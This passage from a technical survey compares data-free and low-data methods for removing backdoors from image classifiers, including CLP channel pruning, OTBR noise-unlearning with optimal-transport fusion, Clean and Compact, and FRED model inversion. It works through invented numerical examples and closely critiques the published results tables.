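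PAD-FT's weak point is its assumption that images with low error are clean, because a backdoored network also fits its poisoned images very well. Zeng and colleagues tested five automatic criteria, one of which instead treats images with low error early in training as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch learn BadNets and Blended images faster than clean ones, but that this difference in speed is unreliable when the user trains only the last layers.

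About half of the target class's images are poisoned in the table's CIFAR-10 networks, and over nine tenths in its CIFAR-100 networks, because each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images of its own. If the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images were selected at random, about 125 of them, or 5%, would be poisoned, several times the share that made I-BAU fail. Xu and colleagues do not report the actual number. The good results on CIFAR-10 mean either that the selection is much better than chance or that limiting activations and retraining one layer tolerates some contamination.

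When they increased the selection from 1,000 to 6,000 images for the BadNets network, accuracy rose and then fell, while the ASR fell and then rose. They attribute these reversals to poisoned images entering the set. Accuracy was 85.34% and the ASR 6.62% with 2,500 images, compared with 82.02% and 10.96% with 4,000. A larger trusted set can therefore give worse results when the method selects its own data.

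### Using the poisoned images that inspection finds

An inspection careful enough to verify clean images will also identify some poisoned ones. Most defences discard these, but SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses both. It trains a network on CIFAR-100 to place similar images close together, then classifies each image in the suspect dataset as clean or poisoned by a vote among the verified images, weighted by similarity. Because SAGE fits no parameters to the verified set, it does not overfit when that set contains only a few dozen examples.

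On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images for each of three attacks that target a single test image without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also report that, against four clean-label backdoor attacks, it was the only defence to suppress the attack without discarding too much data. Its accuracy depended more on how the verified clean images were spread over the classes than on their number.

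SAGE cleans a dataset, and the defender must then train a new network on it, so it does not help someone who has only a trained model. It also needs at least a few confirmed poisoned images. These are hard to find in clean-label attacks, since the professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed most of them.

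## Repair from the weights alone

A defender who has no trusted images can still inspect the suspect model's weights. Working from the weights alone avoids the risk of a contaminated trusted set, but it leaves the defender without clean inputs for locating the backdoor, restoring accuracy or choosing settings. The defender has to rely instead on an assumption about what backdoored weights look like. Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes that the channels that respond to a trigger are far more sensitive to their input than the other channels in their layer.

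### The most a channel can react

A trigger is usually a small change to the picture, yet it changes the network's answer completely. Somewhere in the network, a small difference at the input must become a large one. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures how far this can go. It is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If a channel has a constant of 5, its output changes by at most five times as much as the picture does.

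The exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard to calculate, but the weights give an upper limit. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The largest singular value of W, written σ(W), is the most that this multiplication can lengthen a vector, and so the most it can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The usual activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, never enlarges a difference. The factors therefore multiply, and for channel k in layer l

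L_k ≤ σ(W_k) · σ(W of layer 1) · … · σ(W of layer l − 1)

where W_k holds the weights of that channel alone. All channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so CLP drops those factors and compares only σ(W_k) within the layer.

A convolution slides a small filter across the picture, and its full matrix is enormous. CLP instead arranges the filter's weights in a small table, with one row per input channel and one column per pixel position, and takes the table's largest singular value. This value is no longer a strict upper limit. For a 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, the true factor lies between one and three times this value, ignoring the picture's edges, so two channels with the same score can differ up to threefold in real sensitivity. Zheng and colleagues use the shortcut because it is fast and worked acceptably in their experiments.

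Most image classifiers also apply batch normalisation after each convolution. At test time, this step subtracts a stored mean from the channel's output, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset. The mean and the offset shift every output equally and cancel out of any difference. That leaves

score of channel k = (|γ_k| / s_k) · σ(W_k)

CLP removes every channel whose score exceeds the layer's mean score by more than u standard deviations, and u is its only setting. Dunnett and colleagues trace this cut-off rule to BNP, an earlier pruning method that compares a network's stored batch-normalisation statistics with statistics measured on data.

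### One layer with invented numbers

In this invented example, two filters each read two input channels and are two pixels wide, so each has a two-by-two table of weights. The first, an ordinary filter, has the rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Its largest singular value is 0.4, and with γ = 1 and s = 0.5 its score is 0.8. In the second filter, all four weights are 0.5, so its largest singular value is 1. With γ = 1.55 and s = 0.5, its score is 3.1.

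Suppose the layer has 21 channels, of which ten score 0.8, ten score 1.2 and one scores 3.1. The mean is 1.10 and the standard deviation is 0.49. With u = 3 the cut-off is 2.56, so CLP removes the channel that scores 3.1. With u = 5 the cut-off is 3.54, so CLP keeps it.

Adding two more channels that score 3.1 increases the mean to 1.27 and the standard deviation to 0.73, so the cut-off at u = 3 moves up to 3.47. CLP then removes none of the three, because together they have raised the cut-off above their own score.

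This happens with any rule that sets its cutoff a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. At most a share 1/(1 + u²) of a set of numbers can lie u or more standard deviations above their mean, which is one in ten for u = 3 and one in 26 for u = 5. The limit protects clean accuracy, since at u = 3 CLP can remove at most a tenth of a layer's channels. But if more than a tenth of the channels carry the backdoor and are all about equally sensitive, CLP leaves them all in place.

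### Accuracy and attack success after CLP

Zheng and colleagues first checked that the score identifies the right channels. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, they measured how much the trigger changed each channel's output, a measurement a defender could not make. In some layers, the trigger changed a few channels' outputs far more than the rest, and most of those channels also had unusually high scores.

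They then applied CLP to ResNet-18 networks trained with 10% of the images poisoned, using u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent, excluding target-class images from the ASR.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after CLP | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.9 / 100.0 | 93.5 / 1.4 | 63.0 / 99.9 | 62.9 / 0.6 |
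| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.6 / 93.9 | 93.7 / 1.1 | – | – |
| Trojan | 94.1 / 100.0 | 93.5 / 2.1 | 64.1 / 100.0 | 63.9 / 0.8 |
| Clean-label | 93.1 / 100.0 | 91.9 / 2.8 | 64.9 / 84.7 | 64.7 / 0.4 |
| Blended | 94.2 / 99.6 | 94.1 / 1.9 | 63.3 / 99.7 | 63.1 / 0.7 |
| Input-aware | 93.9 / 97.9 | 92.8 / 9.9 | 61.4 / 98.3 | 59.1 / 8.7 |
| WaNet | 94.5 / 99.7 | 94.1 / 0.6 | 60.8 / 99.9 | 59.5 / 1.6 |
| SSBA | – | – | 66.5 / 99.8 | 63.5 / 0.4 |
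| Average | 94.0 / 98.7 | 93.4 / 2.8 | 63.4 / 97.5 | 62.4 / 1.9 |

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) lost less than a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about one point on Tiny-ImageNet. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) lost 1.5 points of accuracy and left an average attack success rate of 18.2%, mainly because it failed against the all-to-all attack. Neural Attention Distillation did about as well as CLP, but its accuracy and attack success rate match ANP's exactly for three of the seven attacks, probably because of a copying error.

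The paper also varies the share of poisoned images. Its table seems to have the 1% and 10% rows swapped, since the row marked 1% matches the main results at 10%, and the text reports an ASR of about 10% for the clean-label attack at 1% poisoning. With the rows swapped back, CLP left an ASR of 0.7% to 10.0% at 1% poisoning and 0.8% to 6.4% at 5%.

### Choosing the threshold blind

CLP removes more channels as u decreases. In most of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the ASR dropped to almost zero well before accuracy started to fall, and any u between those two points gives a good repair. This range was about 3 to 5 for the Blended attack and narrowest for the clean-label attack, whose channels stood out less.

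The best value of u, the number of standard deviations above the layer mean at which CLP prunes a channel, also depends on the architecture. "Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness" reports a best u of about 9 on VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers, but that value does not work on the other networks tested. The paper recommends a value between 3 and 4 in general, though it uses 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. In a layer of 64 channels, no score can be more than 7.9 standard deviations above the mean, so at u = 9 CLP can't remove anything from the first two layers of a standard VGG-16.

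A defender with a few hundred clean images could lower u and stop just before accuracy falls. A defender with no images has to set u without that check, and a poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) re-tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks trained with a lower learning rate. CLP removed the backdoors, with an average ASR of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100. But average accuracy over the six single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.4 points, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 70.1% to 51.4%, a loss the defender could not have detected from the weights alone.

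### When a backdoor channel does not stand out

A channel's score depends partly on how the network's parameters are scaled. In most layers, multiplying a batch-normalised channel's scale and offset by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by ten leaves the network's output unchanged for every image, but makes the channel's score ten times as high. An attacker who supplies a finished model can do the reverse, lowering a sensitive channel's score until it looks ordinary.

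Ordinary training can also produce backdoors that do not stand out. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters one at a time and measured how much the error rose on clean and on triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of the same importance to the ordinary task, which fits CLP's assumption. But some filters served both tasks, so removing them weakens ordinary recognition as well as the backdoor. DFST and LIRA, two attacks in which the attacker controls training, also tend to leave backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing. CLP would probably miss many of these unless batch normalisation scales them up.

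The score also relies on the fixed standard deviation that batch normalisation stores. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, instead use layer normalisation, which calculates a new divisor for every input. This leaves no constant to multiply into the weights, so the score would have to ignore a step that can greatly change a channel's sensitivity.

Li, Jiang and Yi find the small filters by training the network to increase its loss on clean images, much as RNP does, and checking which weights shrink. The next method also makes the network forget, but it uses random noise instead of clean images.

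### Forgetting random noise

Earlier work had shown that forgetting clean images and forgetting triggered images tend to change the same neurons. In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), the same group, Lin, Liu and colleagues, found that forgetting noise also tends to change those neurons. Their method, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), starts from that finding.

In each of 20 steps, OTBR generates a batch of pictures in which every pixel is a random number between 0 and 1, and gives each picture a random class label. It then adjusts all the weights to raise the error on that batch:

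max over θ of the average of L(f_θ(noise), random label)

No photograph and no other trained network enters the calculation. For every neuron, OTBR then adds up how far the weights have moved:

weight change of neuron j = Σ |weight after forgetting − weight before|

It ranks all neurons by this sum and, in the original network, sets the 5% with the largest change to zero. It does not divide the sum by the number of weights, so the ranking probably favours filters in the deeper layers of a ResNet, which have more weights each.

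The link between forgetting noise and the trigger is not obvious. Lin and colleagues compared forgetting noise with forgetting clean images step by step. During the first few steps, forgetting clean images lowered only the accuracy, while forgetting noise lowered both accuracy and the ASR. After more steps, both ended with low accuracy and a high ASR. Lin and colleagues infer that the two kinds of forgetting change the weights in similar ways. Another possible reason is that the noise images have random labels, so a CIFAR-10 network can get about nine in ten of them wrong by putting them all in one class, and in a backdoored network the easiest class to reach is the target class.

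This account suggests that the weight changes might point to an all-to-all backdoor less clearly, because no single class offers such a shortcut. Lin and colleagues tried only attacks with a single target class.

### Matching and averaging two networks

Pruning by weight change removes the backdoor but also reduces ordinary accuracy, and the defender has no clean images to repair the damage by fine-tuning. OTBR therefore tries to combine the pruned network with the original, which still has its full accuracy.

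Simply averaging the weights of the original and pruned networks does little. The surviving neurons are identical in both, so the average only restores the pruned neurons at half strength, including those that carry the backdoor.

OTBR therefore rearranges the pruned network before averaging, using optimal transport. This is the mathematics of moving material as cheaply as possible, for instance sand from several heaps into several holes when each route has its own cost. In each layer, the heaps are the neurons of the pruned network, all of equal size. The holes are the neurons of the original network, and the size of each hole is proportional to that neuron's weight change during forgetting. The cost of moving sand from a heap to a hole is the distance between the two neurons' weights. If T_ij is the amount that goes from heap i to hole j, and β_j is the size of the hole, then

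transported neuron j = Σ over i of (T_ij / β_j) · (weights of pruned neuron i)

final neuron j = λ · (transported neuron j) + (1 − λ) · (original neuron j)

with λ = 0.5. A small invented case shows what this does. A layer has two clean neurons, A and B, and a backdoor neuron C, and their shares of the total weight change are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. After C is gone, A and B each hold half of the sand. The cheapest plan leaves 0.2 with A and 0.2 with B and moves the remaining 0.3 of each into C. The transported C is then an equal mixture of A and B, and the final C is half its old self and a quarter each of A and B. A and B themselves do not change.

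The same plan also rearranges the next layer's weights on this layer's outputs. In the transported network, the next layer's weights for position C are a mixture of its old weights for A and B, and the final network averages that mixture with the old weights for C. This shrinks the original signal from C twice, once in C itself and once in its outgoing connections, whereas plain averaging shrinks it only once. This is probably part of why the rearrangement works better. Lin and colleagues describe the effect as diluting the backdoor.

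In tests by Lin and colleagues, the fusion worked consistently only when the holes were sized in proportion to weight change. With holes of equal or random size, it failed against some of the attacks.

### How much accuracy the fusion restores

Lin and colleagues compared the pruned network alone, a plain average of the pruned and original networks, and the full method. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for CIFAR-10 networks that use PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18.

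| Attack | Before repair | Pruned only | Plain average | Transport, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
| LF | 93.2 / 99.3 | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |
| Average | 92.7 / 98.0 | 62.2 / 1.8 | 91.0 / 49.7 | 88.8 / 5.5 |

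Pruning lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, and the fusion restored nearly 27 of them. However, the fusion also raised the attack success rate for LF and SSBA, where part of the backdoor came back with the original weights.

The column for pruning alone also shows how well the ranking separates backdoor neurons from useful ones. Removing the top 5% lowered accuracy by about 6 points against BadNets but by 52 against SSBA, so for SSBA many of the neurons that changed most were useful ones. Without the fusion step, OTBR would be useless against that attack. With it, OTBR met the paper's standard for success (ASR below 20% and accuracy loss below 10 points) on all 16 networks, while CLP met it on 2.

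In the available tests, OTBR is less sensitive to its settings than CLP. Lin and colleagues used the same settings on all three of their datasets. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, pruning anywhere from 5% to 25% of the neurons repaired the network, and so did any λ from 0.4 to 0.8. OTBR could fail when the labels came from only a few of the ten classes. They did not repeat these sweeps on the harder attacks, where it is more difficult to lower ASR without losing accuracy.

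Because the share is fixed, OTBR also prunes 5% of the neurons in a network that has no backdoor. One test comes close to showing how this affects a clean model. With only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the BadNets attack barely worked, and the trigger succeeded on 1.23% of images before the repair and 1.21% after it. Accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 90.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet with 1% poisoned, the repair removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 48.3%.

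### Clean and Compact

Phan and colleagues assume that a backdoor depends on a few unusually strong patterns in each layer's weights. Their method, Clean and Compact, weakens those patterns without removing any channel.

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one combination of inputs and writes to one combination of outputs. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and the matrix's rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength. A convolution has more dimensions than a matrix, so Phan and colleagues use a related technique, the Tucker-2 decomposition, which splits the weights into output patterns, input patterns and a small core that connects the two. The method then puts the patterns' singular values in each layer on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

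A pattern whose normalised value v exceeds 4 is then scaled down in the core by the factor

min(4 / v, 1)

so a pattern with v = 8 keeps half its strength, and one with v = 3 is unaffected. A core entry that connects an outlying output pattern with an outlying input pattern shrinks by both factors. The formula in the paper also multiplies by the layer's standard deviation, which does not match the description and would give each layer a different cut-off.

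In the last convolutional layer of a network with a WaNet backdoor, triggered images produced much stronger signals than clean ones. As Phan and colleagues lowered the cut-off, the triggered signals shrank towards the clean ones, which hardly changed. Clean and Compact, like CLP, looks for outlying singular values, but across the whole layer instead of within one channel. It might therefore catch a backdoor spread thinly over many channels, provided they all respond to the same pattern.

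Scaling down loses some accuracy, and Phan and colleagues recover part of it with images generated from the repaired network. They start with 5,120 synthetic images and adjust the pixels until the means and standard deviations of each layer's signals match those stored in batch normalisation, and until the network assigns each image its intended class. They then train the repaired network to imitate the original on these images.

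The repaired network could copy the original's backdoor while learning to imitate it. To prevent this, the method also perturbs each synthetic image to fool the repaired network, then trains that network to differ from the original on the perturbed images. Many of these images are classified as the target class, so they can substitute for triggered images. Training updates only the batch-normalisation layers and takes five passes. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

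| Attack | Before repair | Scaling only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.1 / 98.0 | 92.0 / 14.3 | 93.9 / 96.7 | 92.3 / 4.5 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.7 | 88.6 / 10.8 | 93.4 / 85.0 | 90.6 / 2.6 |
| Input-aware | 94.3 / 99.6 | 92.4 / 1.5 | 93.7 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 0.9 |
| WaNet | 93.7 / 99.3 | 88.1 / 3.0 | 94.0 / 78.9 | 91.5 / 1.8 |

Scaling accounts for most of the backdoor removal. Fine-tuning on synthetic images without scaling leaves every backdoor working on more than three quarters of images. After scaling, the same fine-tuning recovers up to 3.4 points of accuracy and lowers the ASR further. Scaling itself reduces accuracy, by up to 5.6 points for WaNet, which indicates that the model also uses the strongest patterns for ordinary recognition.

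Across six single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced average ASR from 99.4% to 2.2% and average accuracy from 93.7% to 91.8%. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.1%, a much smaller drop than with CLP. Phan and colleagues write that their accuracy is at least two points higher than that of methods that use 1% clean data, but Neural Attention Distillation came within half a point on the six attacks and did slightly better against two all-to-all attacks.

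The method can also compress the network by discarding the weakest patterns, which lowers the rank of each layer. Backdoor removal is a separate step that acts on the strongest patterns. With a quarter of its original 11.17 million parameters, ResNet-18 kept between 89.1% and 92.7% accuracy across eight attacks, with an ASR of at most 4.5%.

Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who applies the scaling step after every pass of training, so that the backdoor has to form without strong patterns. Clean and Compact still reduced the ASR to below 4%. An attacker who hides the backdoor in some other way might do better. All the networks were trained on data with 10% of the images poisoned, so the tests do not show whether a backdoor learned from fewer examples also relies on strong patterns.

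The scaling step should work on a network without batch normalisation, but the recovery step could not, because it needs the stored means and standard deviations to generate images and changes only the batch-normalisation layers. When Phan and colleagues added the recovery step to CLP, average accuracy over the four attacks fell from about 89% to 76%. They suspect this is because CLP also prunes the batch-normalisation layers that the step depends on.

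## Repair with images reconstructed from the suspect model

Clean and Compact generates images from the network's stored statistics, but only to recover accuracy after it has weakened the backdoor. A defender can also use generated images for the whole repair, in place of a trusted set. Model inversion can make these images by adjusting an input until the suspect model assigns it to a chosen class. Researchers first studied inversion as a privacy attack, because it can show what the people in a face recogniser's training data look like. Chen and colleagues' defence, FRED, uses inversion to reconstruct images for every class and gives them to I-BAU, the adversarial unlearning method, as if they were real.

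### Searching over pixels

The simplest form of inversion keeps the suspect model f fixed and looks for an image x that solves

min over x of L(f(x), y)

where y is the chosen class and L is the classification error. The search starts from a random picture, calculates how each pixel affects the error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this until the model is confident that the picture shows class y. Other random starts give more images of the same class. This needs only the suspect model and random noise, so it is strictly data-free.

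In *DeepInspect* (2019), Chen, Fu and colleagues used images reconstructed from the suspect model to repair it. They trained a small generator to produce a trigger for each class, a pattern that makes the model predict that class when added to a reconstructed image. They then added the triggers for the suspected target class to 15% of the reconstructed images, kept the original labels, and fine-tuned the model on the whole set for ten passes. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 98.9% to 8.8%, and accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.1%. On four other models, the ASR fell from at least 97% to below 10%, and accuracy changed by less than a point. All five backdoors used a fixed square or watermark.

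The same kind of images worked much worse with I-BAU and a wider range of triggers. On a GTSRB network with a WaNet backdoor, accuracy fell from 98% to 17%, and the trigger still worked on 97% of images. Chen and colleagues describe the reconstructions as noise-like. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and the model will confidently classify many combinations of them as a stop sign, even though most look nothing like one.

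Optimising pixels to reconstruct images could also reproduce the trigger in them. Some detection methods rely on this. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) adjusts random noise to maximise a network's internal activity, then checks the result for signs of a backdoor. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) recovers the trigger from one clean image, after smoothing the classifier to make its gradients more informative. If target-class images used for repair contained the trigger, they would do the same harm as poisoned images in a trusted set.

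### Searching a generator's inputs

In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) restricted the search to realistic images. Their attack, GMI, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator D is trained to score real images above generated ones.

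GMI first trains the GAN on public images that share no classes with the private training data. It then fixes both networks and searches for the latent vector that solves

min over z of [ λ · L(f(G(z)), y) − D(G(z)) ]

The first term favours images that the suspect model assigns to class y, and the second favours images that the discriminator scores as real. GMI runs 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and keeps the vector with the lowest classification error. The generator provides the features common to all faces or all road signs, while the suspect model provides those that distinguish one class from another.

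This method removes only the need for in-distribution data. The defender still needs real images of roughly the right kind to train the generator, or a generator that someone else has trained on such images.

A realistic image that the model confidently assigns to a class may not show that class. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) re-examined 27 inversion set-ups and found that, in the worst case, the standard evaluation wrongly counted 99% of failed reconstructions as successes. The classifier used for scoring matched those images to the right person, but they did not show that person. Such images would have wrong labels if used for repair.

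### Why realistic images are poor substitutes

Chen and colleagues tested whether better-looking images would give better repairs. On GTSRB, they made one set of images with GMI and another with StyleGAN, a more advanced generator, and ran I-BAU with each set. The StyleGAN images looked almost perfect, but repairing with them left an average ASR more than ten times as high as repairing with real images, and the ASR varied widely between runs. The researchers traced the gap to two kinds of instability.

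The model's predictions on the reconstructed images are too sensitive to changes in the input. If a small change unrelated to the trigger is enough to fool the model on all the images, I-BAU finds that change and trains the model to resist it instead of the trigger. The perturbation that I-BAU found had a size of 41.4 with real images, 32.2 with GMI images and 35.7 with StyleGAN images.

The predictions on reconstructed images also change too easily when the weights change. Training has already brought the error on real images close to its lowest point, so the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the weight updates, is nearly zero. For 90% of real images, its total size was at most 0.001. The reconstructed images had larger and more varied gradients, so fine-tuning on them moved the weights further and accuracy dropped quickly.

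### The two-level search

FRED adds a penalty for each kind of instability to the GMI search. The input penalty is

P_input(z, δ) = −cos( f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ) )

It compares the model's scores for an image with its scores after a perturbation δ. It is lowest, at −1, when the two sets of scores point the same way. The weight penalty is

P_weight(z) = ‖ gradient of L(f(G(z)), y) with respect to the weights ‖₁

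which adds up the sizes of all the weight changes that the image would call for.

Neither penalty, tested alone at increasing strengths, gave both a low ASR and high accuracy. The input penalty lowered the ASR from 27% to 2% but left accuracy between 72% and 82%. The weight penalty gave 94% to 97% accuracy but left the ASR between 37% and 49%.

For that test, δ was random noise. The full method uses the worst perturbation for a whole batch of images, which makes the problem two-level:

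- choose δ to maximise Σ P_input(z_i, δ)
- where each z_i minimises −D(G(z_i)) + λ₁ · L(f(G(z_i)), y) + λ₂ · P_weight(z_i) + λ₃ · P_input(z_i, δ)

Solving this exactly would mean reconstructing a new batch of images for every δ tried. FRED instead repeats three steps for 4,500 rounds in each class:

1. Move the latent vectors a trial step in the direction that lowers P_input.
2. Change δ to raise P_input on the trial images.
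3. Go back to the vectors from before the trial step, and move them to lower the whole sum with the new δ.

The published listing starts δ at zero. The two sets of scores are identical at that point and the slope of P_input is zero, so δ would never change in exact arithmetic. An implementation should start from a small random δ instead.

Chen and colleagues use λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₃ = 10 throughout. For each task, they choose the λ₂ that minimizes the sum of the four terms, which requires neither real images nor the trigger. The defender then labels each reconstructed image with the class it was made for and runs I-BAU on the set.

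### Accuracy and attack success

The tests cover CIFAR-10, GTSRB and PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. They include up to nine attacks, all with a single target class: two nearly invisible triggers (l0-inv and l2-inv), a smooth low-frequency pattern, WaNet, the input-aware attack, the Trojan square and watermark, Blended, and a hidden-trigger attack. FRED generated 40 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other two datasets. The table averages the published clean accuracy and ASR percentages over the attacks. Each row between the first and last shows I-BAU with a different set of images.

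| Images | CIFAR-10, 9 attacks | GTSRB, 8 attacks | PubFig, 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 91.8 / 97.3 | 97.1 / 99.8 | 91.7 / 100.0 |
| Real clean images, same number | 85.0 / 7.1 | 96.6 / 4.5 | 86.0 / 17.0 |
| FRED | 81.0 / 6.1 | 93.0 / 7.1 | 81.7 / 20.3 |
| GMI | 79.1 / 10.4 | 88.1 / 21.9 | 80.0 / 32.7 |
| Pixel search | 45.6 / 25.4 | 62.8 / 25.9 | 14.3 / 34.0 |
| All of the GAN's training images | 48.0 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 32.0 | 4.7 / 3.4 |
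| None (CLP) | 58.0 / 32.2 | 67.8 / 29.3 | 1.7 / 88.0 |

On average, FRED removes backdoors about as well as the same number of clean images, but accuracy is about four points lower on each dataset. Chen and colleagues describe it as on par with, or better than, clean images, but accuracy was at least as high with FRED in 5 of the 20 cases. The largest gap was against l0-inv on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 76% with FRED and 89% with clean images, although FRED also left a lower ASR (6% against 15%).

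I-BAU's weaknesses remain when it uses reconstructed images. On PubFig, it left the Blended trigger working on 44% of images with real data and on 52% with FRED's reconstructed data. FRED's images also work with other repairs. When Chen and colleagues used them for Neural Cleanse on six CIFAR-10 backdoors, the average attack success rate was 14.9%, compared with 16.4% for real images and 29.0% for images from GMI.

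Repairing the model directly with the GAN's training images worked badly. The suspect model had to label them, and it may assign few or none to some classes. The generator and the search therefore add a benefit beyond that of those images.

CLP, which prunes unusually sensitive channels, did far worse here than in its own paper. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large size of some triggers, which can change the output a great deal even when no channel is unusually sensitive. But Zheng and colleagues had used CLP to remove a Blended backdoor and a WaNet backdoor from CIFAR-10 networks almost without loss, so the pruning threshold or how the networks were trained may matter as much.

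### One real image per class

When a defender has a few real images, FRED can use them to guide the search. It adds a penalty on the distance, in the model's last hidden layer, between the features of each reconstructed image and those of the real images of its class. Chen and colleagues combined one real image per class with 20 reconstructed ones and tested the mixture on one attack per dataset.

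| Dataset and attack | 1 real image per class | 20 real images | 1 real and 20 reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, smooth pattern | 93 / 100 | 98 / 1 | 98 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 52 / 18 | 82 / 3 | 85 / 1 |
| PubFig, Trojan watermark | 44 / 35 | 86 / 3 | 86 / 0 |

The mixture did at least as well as 20 real images in all three cases. The CIFAR-10 case is favourable, however, because FRED without any real data had already outperformed real images against that attack.

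In a separate test on GTSRB with the l0-inv trigger, results improved with more reconstructed images and levelled off at about 20 per class. With only one or five images per class, FRED kept accuracy higher than repair with the same number of real images did.

### Removing the stability penalties

An ablation shows how much each penalty contributes to the final result. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for two backdoored networks.

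| Version | GTSRB, Trojan square | PubFig, Trojan watermark |
|---|---|---|
| No stability penalties (GMI) | 86.5 / 10.1 | 70.5 / 26.1 |
| Weight penalty only | 92.7 / 8.6 | 72.3 / 3.3 |
| Input penalty only | 89.3 / 8.3 | 70.6 / 1.6 |
| Both | 94.5 / 5.9 | 83.5 / 2.9 |

On GTSRB, the penalties mainly improve accuracy, and the weight penalty accounts for more of that gain than the other penalty. On PubFig, either penalty alone removes the backdoor, but restoring accuracy takes both. The size of the PubFig effect is uncertain, because the main results for the same dataset and attack list GMI at 83% accuracy and 10% ASR, which would mean the penalties add almost no accuracy.

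Across the nine CIFAR-10 attacks, the penalties raised accuracy by two points and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by four, on average. Over half of the drop in ASR comes from the Trojan square attack, where the ASR fell from 28% to 6%.

### How close the generator's data were

The main tests used generators trained on images similar to the task's data. For PubFig, the GAN was trained on CelebA, another collection of celebrity faces. For GTSRB it was trained on Chinese traffic signs, and for CIFAR-10 on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

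Chen and colleagues also varied the GAN's training data for a CIFAR-10 network with the input-aware backdoor. They measured each dataset's distance from CIFAR-10 with a method based on optimal transport, which works even when the datasets share no classes.

| GAN's training data | Distance from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 324 | 87% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 3,486 | 85% | 5% |
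| Caltech-256 | 3,845 | 80% | 24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4,068 | 89% | 2% |

Tiny-ImageNet is the most distant dataset but gave the best accuracy. Caltech-256 gave the worst, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its 30,609 images were too few to train the GAN well. The number and variety of outside images may therefore matter more to a defender than this measure of distance. But all four datasets contain photographs of everyday objects, so the test does not show what happens when, for example, the suspect model classifies medical scans and the generator has seen only photographs.

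### Why the images should not contain the trigger

FRED uses a backdoored model to guide image generation, so its target-class images could contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested this by generating 100 images per class from GTSRB networks with several backdoors and training a classifier to recognise the triggers. The classifier was perfect on held-out images and detected no triggers in the generated ones. It still detected none after they adjusted the latent vectors to bring each image as close as possible to a copy of itself with the trigger added. A defender can't run this check, because training the classifier requires the trigger.

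Their explanation is that a GAN trained on clean images can't produce triggered ones at all. The argument treats training as a game. The discriminator, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, tries to maximise the difference between its average score on real images and its average score on generated ones, and the generator tries to minimise it. At equilibrium, neither can improve by changing alone. The argument has four steps:

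1. Suppose some latent vector h produces a triggered image. The image still shows a recognisable object, so h cannot be longer than some limit B, beyond which the generator produces only meaningless pictures.
2. The generator changes smoothly. If two latent vectors are a distance d apart, their images are at most L · d apart. All the vectors in a small ball around h therefore produce images close to the triggered one.
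3. Random latent vectors fall into that ball with some probability q greater than zero, so the generator produces such images with at least that probability.
4. Real images never look like this. Either the generator could gain by producing realistic images instead, or the discriminator could gain by giving the triggered ones lower scores. The two are therefore not at equilibrium.

The formal theorem is much weaker than the conclusion that triggered images are impossible. It rules them out only when neither network could gain more than about q/2 by changing, and the proof guarantees only that q is at least

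(1 / (L√2))^p · exp(−B²/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)

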